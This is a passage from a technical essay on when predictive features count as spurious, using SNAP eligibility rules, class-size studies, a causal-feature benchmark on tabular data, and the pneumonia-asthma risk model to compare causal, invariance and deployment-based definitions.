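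Each model is wrong about 15% of households when used in the other state, all of them in the middle group, which includes the family above.

Income is not spurious under the causal definition in either state, because raising a household's income from 120% to 250% of the poverty level would end its benefits in both. A smaller rise, from 120% to 150%, would end them only in Ohio.

Under the invariance definition, income is spurious relative to Ohio and Pennsylvania, because a household at 150% of the federal poverty level receives SNAP with probability 0 in Ohio and 1 in Pennsylvania. It is not spurious relative to Ohio and Oklahoma, because both states have the same gross income limit and no asset limit.

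The target-distribution verdict depends on who the model is used on as well as where. Across all Ohio households, the Pennsylvania model has an error rate of 15%. Without income or any other recorded information, the best prediction is that nobody receives SNAP, which is wrong for 20% of households, so income is not spurious. But suppose an Ohio charity uses the model only on families with incomes between 100% and 200% of the poverty level, and 300 in every 1,000 of them are below 130%. The model is now wrong about 70% of these families, and predicting that nobody receives SNAP is wrong about 30%, so income is spurious in that deployment.

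The simplification matters because in reality not everyone in the middle group would receive benefits. If 40% of that group did in Pennsylvania, the most accurate yes-or-no rule learned there would answer "no" for the whole group, which is also the right answer in Ohio. The model would then lose no accuracy when moved to Ohio. Income would still be spurious under the invariance definition, because the group's probability of receiving benefits would be 0.4 in Pennsylvania and 0 in Ohio. Anyone who used the model's probabilities to estimate the number of recipients in Ohio would overestimate it by 60 households in every 1,000.

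### The reply that a cause was left out

A causal theorist can reply that nothing unstable has happened. Write L for the state's limit. The rule is then

receives SNAP = 1 if income ≤ L, and 0 otherwise,

and this rule is the same in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Only the value of L differs. The premise that causes are stable, as stated by Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, concerns the complete set of the label's direct causes, and income alone isn't complete. On this view, the variation between states shows only that somebody left a cause out, as with the unrecorded pest in the crop example.

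For the gross-income test, the reply is correct and useful. A developer with the department's chart can divide each household's income by its state's limit. The family above is at 115% of Ohio's limit and 75% of Pennsylvania's, and in both states a household receives SNAP if the figure is 100% or less. In the simplified example, this ratio is not spurious under any of the three definitions. A model can also use it to predict eligibility in states with no training data. Texas's limit is 165% of the poverty level, which puts the family at 91% of that limit, so the model would predict that it qualifies.

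But Texas also has an asset limit of $5,000, so the prediction would be wrong if the family had $6,000 in the bank. No amount of data from Ohio and Pennsylvania could have shown that savings matter, because neither state has an asset limit under the policy. In New York, the income limit is 200% for households with dependent-care costs and 150% for others with earnings, so a column giving one limit per state would misclassify some households there.

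To use the reply, an evaluator has to know which variable is missing, have it in the training data, and know its value where the model will be used. The gross limit meets these conditions because the government publishes it. Savings are a known cause, but a dataset may not include them. Other causes are harder to list. Food-policy experts told Texas Public Radio (2026) that language, literacy and immigration-related fears keep some families from applying for school meals. The same barriers could plausibly keep eligible families out of SNAP, and they probably vary from place to place. Even among recorded variables, it is difficult to tell which are causes. Nastl and Hardt's dataset for predicting food-stamp receipt has 28 features. They were confident that 12 were causes and counted 25 as arguably causal.

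When the missing variable can't be recorded, a stand-in sometimes helps. *When Shift Happens* uses food stamps as an example of rules that differ by state, and simulates a hidden common cause whose average differs between environments. In a regression on the recorded cue alone, the outcome falls as the cue rises, although the two rise together within each environment. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the cue's mean and spread, gives the right direction, because those statistics carry information about the hidden variable.

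This would not help much with the SNAP limit, because Ohio and Pennsylvania could have identical income distributions but different limits. The state's name could stand in for the limit in both states, but it would not help in Texas, and it would be misleading in Pennsylvania if the proposed rule took effect.

The limit differs from a hidden common cause in another way too. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, study a linear model that reduces, with a single cue, to

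X = E + W, Y = X + E + U,

where E is a hidden common cause and W and U are independent noise. Raising X by one unit always raises Y by one unit. But if W has variance 1 and E has variance v, the best linear prediction of Y from X is X multiplied by 1 + v/(v + 1). The multiplier is 1.5 in an environment where v = 1 and 1.75 where v = 3. Someone who set X at random would find an effect of 1 in both places, so here a stable effect does lie behind the unstable correlation.

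If researchers randomly gave some SNAP households pay rises that took them from 120% to 150% of the poverty level, they would find that the rise ended benefits in Ohio but left eligibility unchanged in Pennsylvania. Because the effect of income differs between the two states, even a perfect experiment in one would give the wrong answer for the other unless the researchers also knew the income limits.

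### When the reply cannot be wrong

The reply also becomes impossible to contradict with data if it allows any variable to be added afterwards. If the relation between a cue X and the label Y varies between environments, the added variable H can be the name of the environment. P(Y | X, H) then cannot vary between environments, because H already identifies the environment each example came from. Someone defending the reply can therefore always claim that the full mechanism is invariant. That claim is also true for effects of the label and for accidental correlations, so it gives no reason to trust causes more than other cues.

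An appeal to a missing variable becomes testable when the theorist names the variable and predicts what will happen where its value is known. If income and the gross limit were the whole mechanism, households with the same income should have the same chance of receiving SNAP in Ohio and Oklahoma. Suppose the data showed a difference. A theorist who suggested that more Oklahomans had trouble with the application forms, and then measured this, would be making a new claim that could also fail. Saying only that there must be some other cause would protect the old claim from the evidence.

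Changes in the law make it harder to say what the full mechanism is. Before July 2025, a healthy 57-year-old who lived alone without a job could receive SNAP with no time limit. As the Congressional Research Service explains, a law passed that month extended the three-month limit to people of that age. The outcome could therefore change even if the person's income and the state's gross limit stayed the same. A theorist can say that the mechanism changed, or that it stayed fixed and one of its causes, the law, took a new value. Both descriptions fit the facts equally well, but the stability result applies only under the second. Unless the theorist chooses one beforehand, requiring a fixed mechanism does not rule anything out.

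The proposed rule would allow a fairer test. If it takes effect as written, two predictions follow from the reply. First, a Pennsylvania family at 150% of the poverty level, with no disabled or older member and no qualifying TANF assistance, will stop qualifying for food assistance, as such a family in Ohio already does not qualify. Second, savings will start to matter in both states for households that rely on the ordinary rules. Data from 2029 could show either prediction to be wrong.

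### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

Few causes outside the law have a published list of the conditions they depend on. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss the well-known case of class size in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). In the late 1980s, an experiment in Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to smaller or ordinary classes, and those in the smaller classes did better on tests. In 1996, California began paying its schools to reduce class sizes in the early grades, but evaluators found little sign of the same benefit. They had no randomly chosen comparison group, so they may have missed some of it.

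Cartwright and Hardie argue that small classes help only alongside other things, such as enough good teachers and rooms. California cut class sizes quickly across the whole state, so schools had to hire many inexperienced teachers and take over space they had used for other activities. The Tennessee experiment was much smaller and did not create such shortages.

The reply about missing causes applies here too, and an evaluator could test part of it by comparing classes of the same size with similarly qualified teachers. But California's policy changed the supply of teachers as well as class sizes. By holding teacher quality fixed, the evaluator would estimate the direct effect of class size, while a government deciding whether to pay for the policy needs to know the total effect, including the effect of the hiring.

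Cartwright thinks most causal regularities are narrow in this way. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that they depend on a "nomological machine", a stable arrangement of parts that produces regular behaviour as long as nothing interferes. She has also used a Rube Goldberg cartoon in which flying a kite out of a window sharpens a pencil, through a chain of steps involving moths and a woodpecker. Flying the kite causes the pencil to become sharp in that room, but nobody would expect it to do so in a room without the same setup.

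This view is compatible with the causal theorist's reply, since Cartwright agrees that the effect can return if the supporting conditions do. However, it changes what an evaluator can conclude from a causal finding. The Tennessee experiment is good evidence that small classes raised scores there, but expecting the same in California required separate evidence that its schools could find enough teachers and classrooms.

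## Causal and non-causal features in sixteen tabular prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt tested whether a model that uses only causes of the label does better in a new environment than one that uses every available feature. They compared the two on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In every task, the model with all the features did better or was level within the error bars. They give the class sizes in Tennessee and California as a reason why social scientists may not be surprised by these findings.

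Each task's data form a table whose columns are features, such as a person's age or education, and each feature is a cue in the sense used so far. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for studying how models perform in new environments. The study calls environments "domains". The researchers train the models in some environments and test them in another that they held back. Five tasks illustrate the range.

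| Label | Environments | Held back for testing | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Effects of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | US census divisions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education levels | No high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting in a presidential election | US census regions | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Hypertension | Body-mass categories | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
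| Death in hospital after intensive care | Insurance types | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

### Sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort the features. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it would be hard to argue that the label affects it. The larger "arguably causal" set contains the causal features, features whose influence could run both ways, and features whose influence on the label is plausible but uncertain. A feature is anti-causal if the label almost certainly affects it and it would be hard to argue that it affects the label. Some features, such as a voter's opinion on gun control, belong to none of these groups.

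In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, the causal features are sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because diabetes can also affect them. Insulin treatment can cause weight gain, and people with diabetes have a reason to eat differently. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease are effects of the label, and so is health insurance, since the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get it.

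The strict rule excludes some features that nearly everyone would call causes. Education and occupation affect what a person earns, but income can also pay for college, so the causal set for the income task contains only age, gender, race and place of birth. The causal set for deaths after intensive care contains age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, but excludes every measurement of how ill the patient is.

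The worst-case guarantee for causal models assumes that the data include all the direct causes, so it doesn't apply to sets like these. The arguably causal sets come closer to including them all, but may also include some effects of the label. Nastl and Hardt describe both kinds of set as approximations, and add that hidden common causes may explain some of the relationships.

### Accuracy in old and new environments

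For each set of features, the researchers trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, including ensembles of decision trees and neural networks, and tried 50 settings for each kind. They chose the settings by accuracy on validation data drawn from the training environments, so the held-back environment could not influence the choice. The main comparison used about 42,000 models.

In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the best accuracy in both the training environments and the held-back one, up to error bars. Models with the arguably causal features also had better accuracy in both than models with the causal features in all 16 tasks, again up to error bars. Eight tasks had enough training environments for methods that look for invariant relationships, such as invariant risk minimization. None of these methods improved on ordinary models with the arguably causal features.

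The full set adds both probable causes and non-causes to the causal set, so comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of the non-causes. In the task of predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, five of the 40 features are causal and 39, including those five, are arguably causal. The full set therefore adds 34 possible causes and one other feature, so a gain over the causal set is little evidence about whether non-causes are useful.

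In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common label for everyone, so they provide little evidence about stability. Suppose the chance of diabetes ranges from 5% to 30% depending on the four causal features. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is then "no" for everyone, and it remains so in an environment where the range is 10% to 45%. The relation between the causes and the label has changed, but accuracy changes only because more people have diabetes. In the actual diabetes task, all the feature sets and a constant "no" scored within about one percentage point of each other in the training environments. The overall findings still held for balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each label so that a constant answer scores 50%.

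Nastl and Hardt also measured the shift gap, which is accuracy in the held-back environment minus accuracy in the training environments. In seven tasks, models with all features lost significantly less accuracy than models with causal features. Models with causal features lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they always chose the majority label.

The shift gap is hard to interpret, because accuracy can fall without any change in how the cues relate to the label. *When Shift Happens*, which reused several of the datasets, reports that invariant risk minimization was 67.91% accurate on the income task in training and 60.20% accurate in the held-back environment, with identical results across five random seeds. That pattern suggests the model predicted the same label for everyone. If so, its accuracy fell by nearly eight points only because that label was less common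 in New England than in training. An ordinary neural network's accuracy fell only from 82.92% to 81.46%.

Nastl and Hardt suggest one reason why using all features works. If the environments contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best predictor in one is also the best in the others, so a developer should approximate it with every feature available. This is correct when the proportions depend only on the features, but it can fail when they depend on the label. In the medical test example, the best rule changed with the share of patients who were ill.

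### Adding effects of the label

Five tasks (income, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and poverty) allow a cleaner test of non-causes because they include features that Nastl and Hardt classify as effects of the label. For unemployment, one such feature is the number of weeks a person worked in the past year. Models that used only the effects did no better in the training environments than always predicting the same label, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the held-back environment. Yet in all five tasks, adding the effects to the causes improved accuracy in the held-back environment.

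The researchers call this astounding. Part of the explanation may be that a cue raises accuracy only if it changes some of the model's predictions. Suppose the odds of diabetes are 1 to 5 for a person with neither obesity nor hypertension, and each condition triples the odds. A person with hypertension alone has odds of 3 to 5, or a 38% chance, so the best prediction is still "no". A person with both has odds of 9 to 5, or a 64% chance, so the best prediction is "yes". If fewer than four in ten people with either condition have the other, a model given only one of the cues predicts "no" for everybody. Adding the second cue can raise accuracy because the model can then predict "yes" for people with both conditions.

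Hypertension is spurious here under the causal definition, because lowering a person's blood pressure would not remove their diabetes. A developer who dropped every feature that is spurious under this definition would have had lower accuracy in the new environment in each of the five tasks.

### The skill feature in ASSISTments

ASSISTments is an online tutoring program. The label is whether a student answers a problem correctly on the first attempt, and the environments are schools. Nine of the 15 features are causal. One is the student's first action, which can determine the label by itself because the program marks a problem as wrong if the student asks for a hint. Another is the skill the problem tests, such as rounding. If a teacher swapped an easy skill for a hard one, more students would get the problem wrong, so skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

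To check whether a single misclassified feature could explain their results, Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time. They also tried 500 random sets of features per task. In every task except ASSISTments, none of these random sets significantly beat the full set in the held-back environment. In ASSISTments a few did, and all of them lacked the skill feature. The causal set also beat the full set in ASSISTments when skill was removed from the causal set.

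Skill is therefore spurious under the target-distribution definition, relative to the held-back schools, but not under the causal one. Nastl and Hardt do not explain the result. Schools may teach skills in different orders, so that rounding is revision at one school and new at another. Skill would then resemble income in the food-assistance example, as a cause whose effect depends on something missing from the data. Whatever the explanation, the exception does not support selecting features by causation, since the improvement came from dropping a cause.

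### Instability as evidence of a wrong label

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmark results do not contradict causal theory. They chose income, voting and public health coverage, three tasks in which the full feature set beat the causal set by the most. They then used plots from the original study's appendix to examine how much each feature's relation to the label shifts between environments.

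Many features that the study labels causal shifted the most. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age and difficulties with memory and sight in the coverage task. Many features outside the causal groups shifted little or not at all. According to Machlanski and colleagues, the full models did better because they could use these stable features.

This is a plausible explanation of the accuracy results, and it suggests that stability is a better guide than causation to which features will be useful. But the three tasks were selected for their large differences in accuracy. The explanation would be stronger if the causal features were also more stable in the tasks where the differences were small.

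Machlanski and colleagues infer from the shifts that either the causal labels are wrong or some common causes were not recorded. This assumes that a correctly labelled cause would have a stable relation to the outcome if there were no hidden common cause, which is close to the claim Nastl and Hardt set out to test. If a feature loses the label "causal" whenever its relation to the outcome shifts, no benchmark could show that causes generalise badly.

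A real cause can also look unstable for reasons the two explanations don't cover. The plots show one feature at a time, whereas the theory guarantees stability only given all the direct causes together. In the crop example, the unrecorded pest made drought look unstable even though the pest didn't affect drought.

Checking the labels without assuming stability requires separate evidence, ideally from interventions, and some features have it. Nastl and Hardt cite research that used experiments to support education as a cause of voting, and a field experiment on employers' hiring to support disability as a cause of unemployment. If education predicted voting differently in the South, that would not show the voting experiments were wrong. Other labels, such as marital status as a cause of diabetes, have weaker support, and some of them may well be mistaken.

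The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind causal generalisation do not hold in these datasets, and Nastl and Hardt had already said that real tabular data are unlikely to meet those assumptions.

### A simulation with a mislabelled cause

To show when causal features do better, Machlanski and colleagues generated artificial data with the equation

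y = ax + s(b · r) + noise,

where x is "the causal feature", r is a list of "non-causal features" and s controls their relation to the outcome y. In training, s is 1. When s was also 1 in the test data, the model with all features did better. When s was −1, the model with x alone did better.

The equation generates y from r as well as x. Setting r to a different value would change y, so r is a cause of y under the causal definition. If we instead read the equation as describing only a statistical pattern, it does not make x a cause either.

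Suppose r is a single feature with variance 1, independent of x, b = 1, and the noise has variance 1. The model trained on both features then has a squared error of 1 + (1 − s)² in the test data, and the model trained on x alone has 1 + s². These errors are 1 and 2 when s = 1, and 5 and 2 when s = −1. The model without r has the lower error whenever s is below ½.

The simulation therefore shows that dropping a cue, even one that is a cause of the outcome, can help when the cue's relation to the outcome weakens or reverses. To show that causes have an advantage over non-causes, the simulation would need r to be a non-cause, such as an effect of the label. The earlier example from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues meets this condition, because the label helps to produce the cue.

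### A hidden common cause and a stand-in for it

*When Shift Happens* offers an explanation of why recorded causes can be unstable and why non-causes can help. Suppose a hidden common cause U influences both the recorded cues X and the label Y, and U has a different distribution in each environment. Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, write the label's distribution given the recorded cues as an average over the hidden variable:

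P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U = u) × P(U = u | X), summed over the values u.

Even if the first factor is the same everywhere, the second changes with the distribution of U, so P(Y | X) usually changes too.

In the main simulation from *When Shift Happens*, pooling the environments reverses the trend within each one, an effect that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The appendix gives equations that produce a similar reversal:

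X = 0.3U + noise, Y = X − 2U + noise, W = 0.1U + noise.

Here W is a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden cause U but has no effect on Y. U averages −2 in one training environment and 2 in the other.

Setting X one unit higher always raises Y by one unit. But from the first environment to the second, the average of X rises from −0.6 to 0.6 while the average of Y falls from 3.4 to −3.4. Y falls because U is higher in the second environment and lowers Y by more than X raises it. If U has a variance of 1 within each environment, and the noise in X and the noise in Y each have a variance of 1, the slope within each environment is 0.45, but the best line through the pooled data has a slope of −1.07.

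Adding W to the regression restores the right direction. If its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the coefficient of X becomes 0.53. The appendix tests models in new environments where U averages 0 and 4. With the variances above, the squared errors there would be as follows.

| Predictor | U averages 0 | U averages 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on X alone | 7.2 | 37.6 |
| Trained on X and W | 3.7 | 5.3 |
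| Refitted on X alone in the new environment | 4.7 | 4.7 |

W is spurious under the causal definition, yet a developer who has only the training data does far better with it in both environments.

The target-distribution definition compares the model trained with W to the best predictor without W (the last row), even if nobody could find that predictor without labelled data from the deployment. Measured by squared error, W is not spurious where U averages 0, because the model's error of 3.7 is below the predictor's 4.7. W is spurious where U averages 4, because the model's error rises to 5.3, even though leaving W out in training would have raised it to 37.6.

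The benchmark has the same limitation. Nastl and Hardt trained all their models without data from the held-back environment, so their finding that leaving out non-causal features in training did not help doesn't show that those features are non-spurious under the target-distribution definition. The skill feature in ASSISTments is clearly spurious under that definition, because models trained without it did better.

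In the simulations for *When Shift Happens*, adding up to 20 stand-ins reduced the error, and so did making a single stand-in less noisy. The experiments on real data used the three nested feature sets from the original study. The accuracies below, in percent, are averages over several datasets and five random settings of each model. (The number of datasets is eight in one place in the paper and six in another.)

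| Method | Training environments: causal | Arguably causal | All | New environment: causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 81.24 | 84.84 | 85.22 | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Neural network | 80.51 | 81.93 | 83.64 | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 80.92 | 83.76 | 78.40 | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 67.91 | 68.22 | 71.17 | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
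| Risk extrapolation | 54.39 | 62.32 | 59.74 | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

Group DRO trains a model to do well in its worst environment, and risk extrapolation penalises differences in error between environments. All five methods were more accurate in the new environment with the full set of features than with the causal set. For XGBoost, the most accurate method, the arguably causal features added 6.8 points and the remaining features added 0.3. The remaining features slightly reduced accuracy in the new environment for three of the other methods, though differences of about a point may not be meaningful when the settings are random. These averages are stronger evidence for keeping features that might be causes than for keeping features known not to be causes.

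The evidence that hidden common causes explain the real results is indirect. *When Shift Happens* infers their presence from changes in the observed distributions and lists candidates suggested by the language model GPT-4o. For food assistance, these include local economic conditions and attitudes to welfare. But a different income limit for food assistance would also change its relation to income, without being a common cause of both. The estimated size of the shifts is also unreliable. For seven of the eight datasets, the estimate of how much the environment reveals about the label once the features are known is about 2, but the maximum for a yes-or-no label is one bit.

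The abstract for the 2026 conference version of *When Shift Happens* also claims a proof that generalisation requires relationships specific to each environment. The proof relies on an equation that sets the information predictions carry about the label equal to the information the cues carry within environments, minus whatever the model leaves unused. The equation does not hold in general. Suppose U is always 0 in one environment and always 1 in another, X copies U, and the label is 1 only if X and U are both 1. X then predicts the label perfectly in the pooled data, but nothing varies within either environment, so the equation gives zero information. The example with the stand-in does not depend on this equation.

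### Shifts too mild to favour causes

The worst-case guarantee covers interventions of any size, whereas each of the 16 tasks tests one real environment. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in new environments only after a strong shift. The calculation with x and r shows why a mild shift may not be enough, since dropping r helps only if its effect falls below half its strength in training. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about moving a model between regions or schools like those in the data, but weak evidence about a deployment where some relationships might disappear or reverse.

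Nastl and Hardt mention another abrupt change, from a 2019 study by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. A 2008 change to the clinical information system altered the recorded measurements, and models trained on the raw data became much less accurate. Models held up surprisingly well if experts had first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts, so that different recordings of the same bodily quantity counted as one.

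Nastl and Hardt say this may support causal modelling if the clinical concepts reflect causal relationships. It could also support choosing features for their stability, because a new computer system changes how staff record blood pressure but not what high blood pressure implies about a patient's prognosis.

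## Asthma as a predictor of survival from pneumonia

What a medical condition implies about a patient's prognosis can depend on how doctors respond to it. A well-known example comes from a 1990s US research project on pneumonia, which killed about one in ten patients hospitalised with it. The researchers hoped that a model could identify which patients were at low enough risk to be treated at home. As Caruana (2017) summarised the plan in a talk, hospitals would admit high-risk patients, while low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics and call if they didn't feel better.

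Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight models, including logistic regression, a neural network and a set of learned if-then rules. Their data covered 14,199 adults who were inpatients at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each record contained 46 variables, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma, and showed whether the patient died in hospital. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested the models on the other 4,352. Of the 30% of test patients the models rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% had died, compared with 11% of the whole test set.

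*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule-learning program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, according to the paper. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than others. Without hospital care they would have been at much higher risk, so a model that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent home the patients who most needed care.

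Caruana and colleagues then trained a newer kind of model on the same 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate score for each variable and for a few pairs of variables, so a doctor can inspect and change each one. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains the scores for lung disease and chest pain too.

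### What the papers do and do not report

The researchers saw the asthma pattern in the learned rules and in logistic regression. They inferred that the neural networks had learned it too, but could not see it in them directly. They knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what other dangerous patterns might be hidden inside. They never used the networks on patients, although people often retell the story as if a neural network had advised doctors to send asthma patients home.

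The 1997 paper does not report the finding and mentions asthma only in lists of variables. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule-learning program, but its example rules concern age, blood oxygen and blood pressure. The story therefore depends on an account that one of the original researchers published with new colleagues about 20 years later, although the newer model confirms the statistical pattern.

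The evidence for the intensive-care explanation is weaker. Caruana and colleagues don't give a death rate for asthma patients or say how many went to intensive care. The database also contains only hospitalized patients. If doctors admitted asthma patients with mild pneumonia but sent similar patients without asthma home, the asthma patients in the database would have been less ill on average, and more of them would have survived even with ordinary care. The models adjust for recorded signs of severity, but doctors may have noticed others. The rest of this section uses the intensive-care explanation, which is plausible and makes the problem easy to see.

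### Two paths with opposite signs

On that explanation, asthma affects the risk of death along two paths:

asthma → death (raises the risk)

asthma → intensive care → death (lowers the risk)

Write A for asthma, T for the place of treatment and Y for death, with 1 meaning yes and 0 meaning no. The total effect under existing care includes both paths, because doctors respond to asthma as they usually do:

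P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)).

The direct effect holds the place of treatment fixed at some value t:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1, T = t)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0, T = t)).

In an invented example, hospitals send every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care and everyone else to an ordinary ward. The patients are otherwise alike. The table shows each group's chance of dying in both places, including the one where these hospitals never send that group.

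| Place of treatment | Without asthma | With asthma | Direct effect of asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 5% | 6% | +1 point |
| Ordinary ward | 12% | 20% | +8 points |
| Home | 14% | 30% | +16 points |

The hospitals' records show only two of these risks, 6% for asthma patients in intensive care and 12% for other patients on the ward. The total effect of asthma is therefore −6 percentage points, even though asthma raises the risk wherever patients are treated. A model trained at one of these hospitals predicts the right risk for both groups at all the others, whatever share of their patients have asthma.

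Now suppose one hospital lets the model decide, and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%. (A real model would combine many cues and use a much lower cut-off.)

| Per 1,000 patients | Deaths the model predicts | Deaths under existing care | Deaths when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 6 | 6 | 30 |
| 900 without asthma | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| All | 114 | 114 | 138 |

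The model sends all the asthma patients home because they did well in intensive care, and 24 more of them die.

### The three verdicts

Asthma is not spurious under the causal definition, whether the evaluator counts total or direct effects, because changing whether a patient has asthma would change the risk of death. But the total effect lowers the risk while the direct effect raises it, and the model has learned the total effect. If 12% of asthma patients died in intensive care instead of 6%, the total effect would be zero, although asthma would still more than double the risk for someone treated at home.

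Asthma is also not spurious under the invariance definition if all the hospitals compared send asthma patients to intensive care. Adding a hospital that treated them on an ordinary ward would change this verdict, because 20% of them would die there. The real database covered hospitals in 23 states, but even a database that broad can't reveal the problem if all its hospitals follow the same practice. Neither Cooper and colleagues nor Caruana and colleagues report a comparison between hospitals.

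For the planned use, asthma is spurious under the target-distribution definition. Squared error is a more informative measure here than yes-or-no accuracy, because everyone's risk is below 50% and a yes-or-no prediction would be "survives" for all patients. When the model is used to decide who goes home, its average squared error is 0.122, compared with 0.119 for a predictor that doesn't use asthma and gives everyone the new average risk of 13.8%.

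This comparison holds the deployment conditions fixed, but here they depend partly on which model is used. A model trained without asthma would give everyone a risk of 11.4% and send nobody home, so existing care would continue and the model's error would be 0.101. Asthma is also spurious when each model is judged under the conditions it helps create, but the two comparisons could disagree in other cases. Neither comparison includes the extra deaths, which should matter most to the hospital.

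The verdict is different if the model has no influence on care. According to Cooper and colleagues, the company that assembled the database mainly wanted to adjust hospitals' death rates for how ill their patients were. The model that includes asthma forecasts deaths under existing care slightly more accurately than the one without it, so asthma is not spurious for this purpose.

### Why past records cannot provide the test

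In the invented example, the death rate among asthma patients depends on where doctors treat them, and using the model changes where they are treated. Deploying the model therefore alters the relation it relies on, whereas in the food-assistance example a change in the law could alter the relation between income and benefits. A test set drawn from past records reflects the old treatment decisions, so even an unlimited number of records would still give the 6% figure. Reweighting the records wouldn't help either, because no asthma patient in them was at home.

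The real project had the same difficulty. The doctors wanted a death rate of around 1% among patients the model classified as low risk. Ambrosino and colleagues found a set of rules that met this target. It classified 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 had died. But all 1,521 had received hospital care. The records also gave each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, and a doctor deciding whether to admit the patient would not yet have had some of those findings.

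The main gap, which both papers from the 1990s acknowledge, is that using the models to choose where to treat people requires assuming that patients with very little risk of dying in hospital would also have very little risk at home. In the invented example, this assumption fails badly for patients with asthma.

### Would a causal analysis have caught the fault?

A causal theorist can reply that the fault lay in analysing the wrong intervention. The causal definition concerns changes to the cue, but a hospital can't choose whether a patient has asthma. It can choose where to treat the patient, so it needs to know the effect of that choice:

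P(Y = 1 | do(T = home), A) − P(Y = 1 | do(T = usual hospital care), A).

In the example, going home adds 24 percentage points to the risk for patients with asthma and 2 points for the others. The records contained no patients at home, so nobody could have estimated these numbers from them.

This reply is strong because Cooper and colleagues identified the missing information without mentioning the asthma rule, and their warning applies to every cue in the model. A doctor reading the rules is likely to catch only the surprising ones. Suppose 30% of diabetes patients would die if sent home, but extra hospital care reduced their death rate to 14%, compared with 12% for other patients. The model would correctly treat diabetes as raising the risk, so a doctor might see nothing wrong, but it would badly underestimate the danger of sending those patients home.

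To supply the missing number, the analyst needs to know how doctors choose treatments, what happens to comparable patients at home, and how doctors will act on the model's score. Recording who went to intensive care is not enough, since in a real hospital patients without asthma usually go there because they are gravely ill. If 30% of those patients died, compared with 6% of the asthma patients, asthma would look protective even among patients in the same unit. To correct for this, the analyst needs a record of the signs of severity that led doctors to send patients there.

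Cooper and colleagues note that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would give the best data for prediction but would be unethical, because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggest instead giving the model to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' results with those of other doctors' patients. They also planned to predict outcomes separately for home and hospital treatment, using another dataset that included people treated at home.

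Without such evidence, a developer can only patch the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma score or making it positive. Deleting asthma and retraining may not remove the whole pattern, because the data also record wheezing, which could partly stand in for asthma. Making the score positive requires someone to decide how dangerous asthma is for a pneumonia patient treated at home, and the hospital records provide no estimate of that.

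### Models that change the care they predict

In the invented example, the hospital would eventually notice the problem, because the model predicts 6 deaths among asthma patients and 30 die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a harmful model can instead appear to improve.

They describe a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. It treats only those a model predicts will live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment, while 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive that long with treatment and 20% without. Everyone used to receive radiotherapy, so the new policy lowers survival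 from 40% to 20% in the fast-growing group and leaves it at 60% in the other. Because the gap between the groups is wider, the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

A common measure of this separation is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. With equal numbers in the two groups, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 as the policy harms patients.

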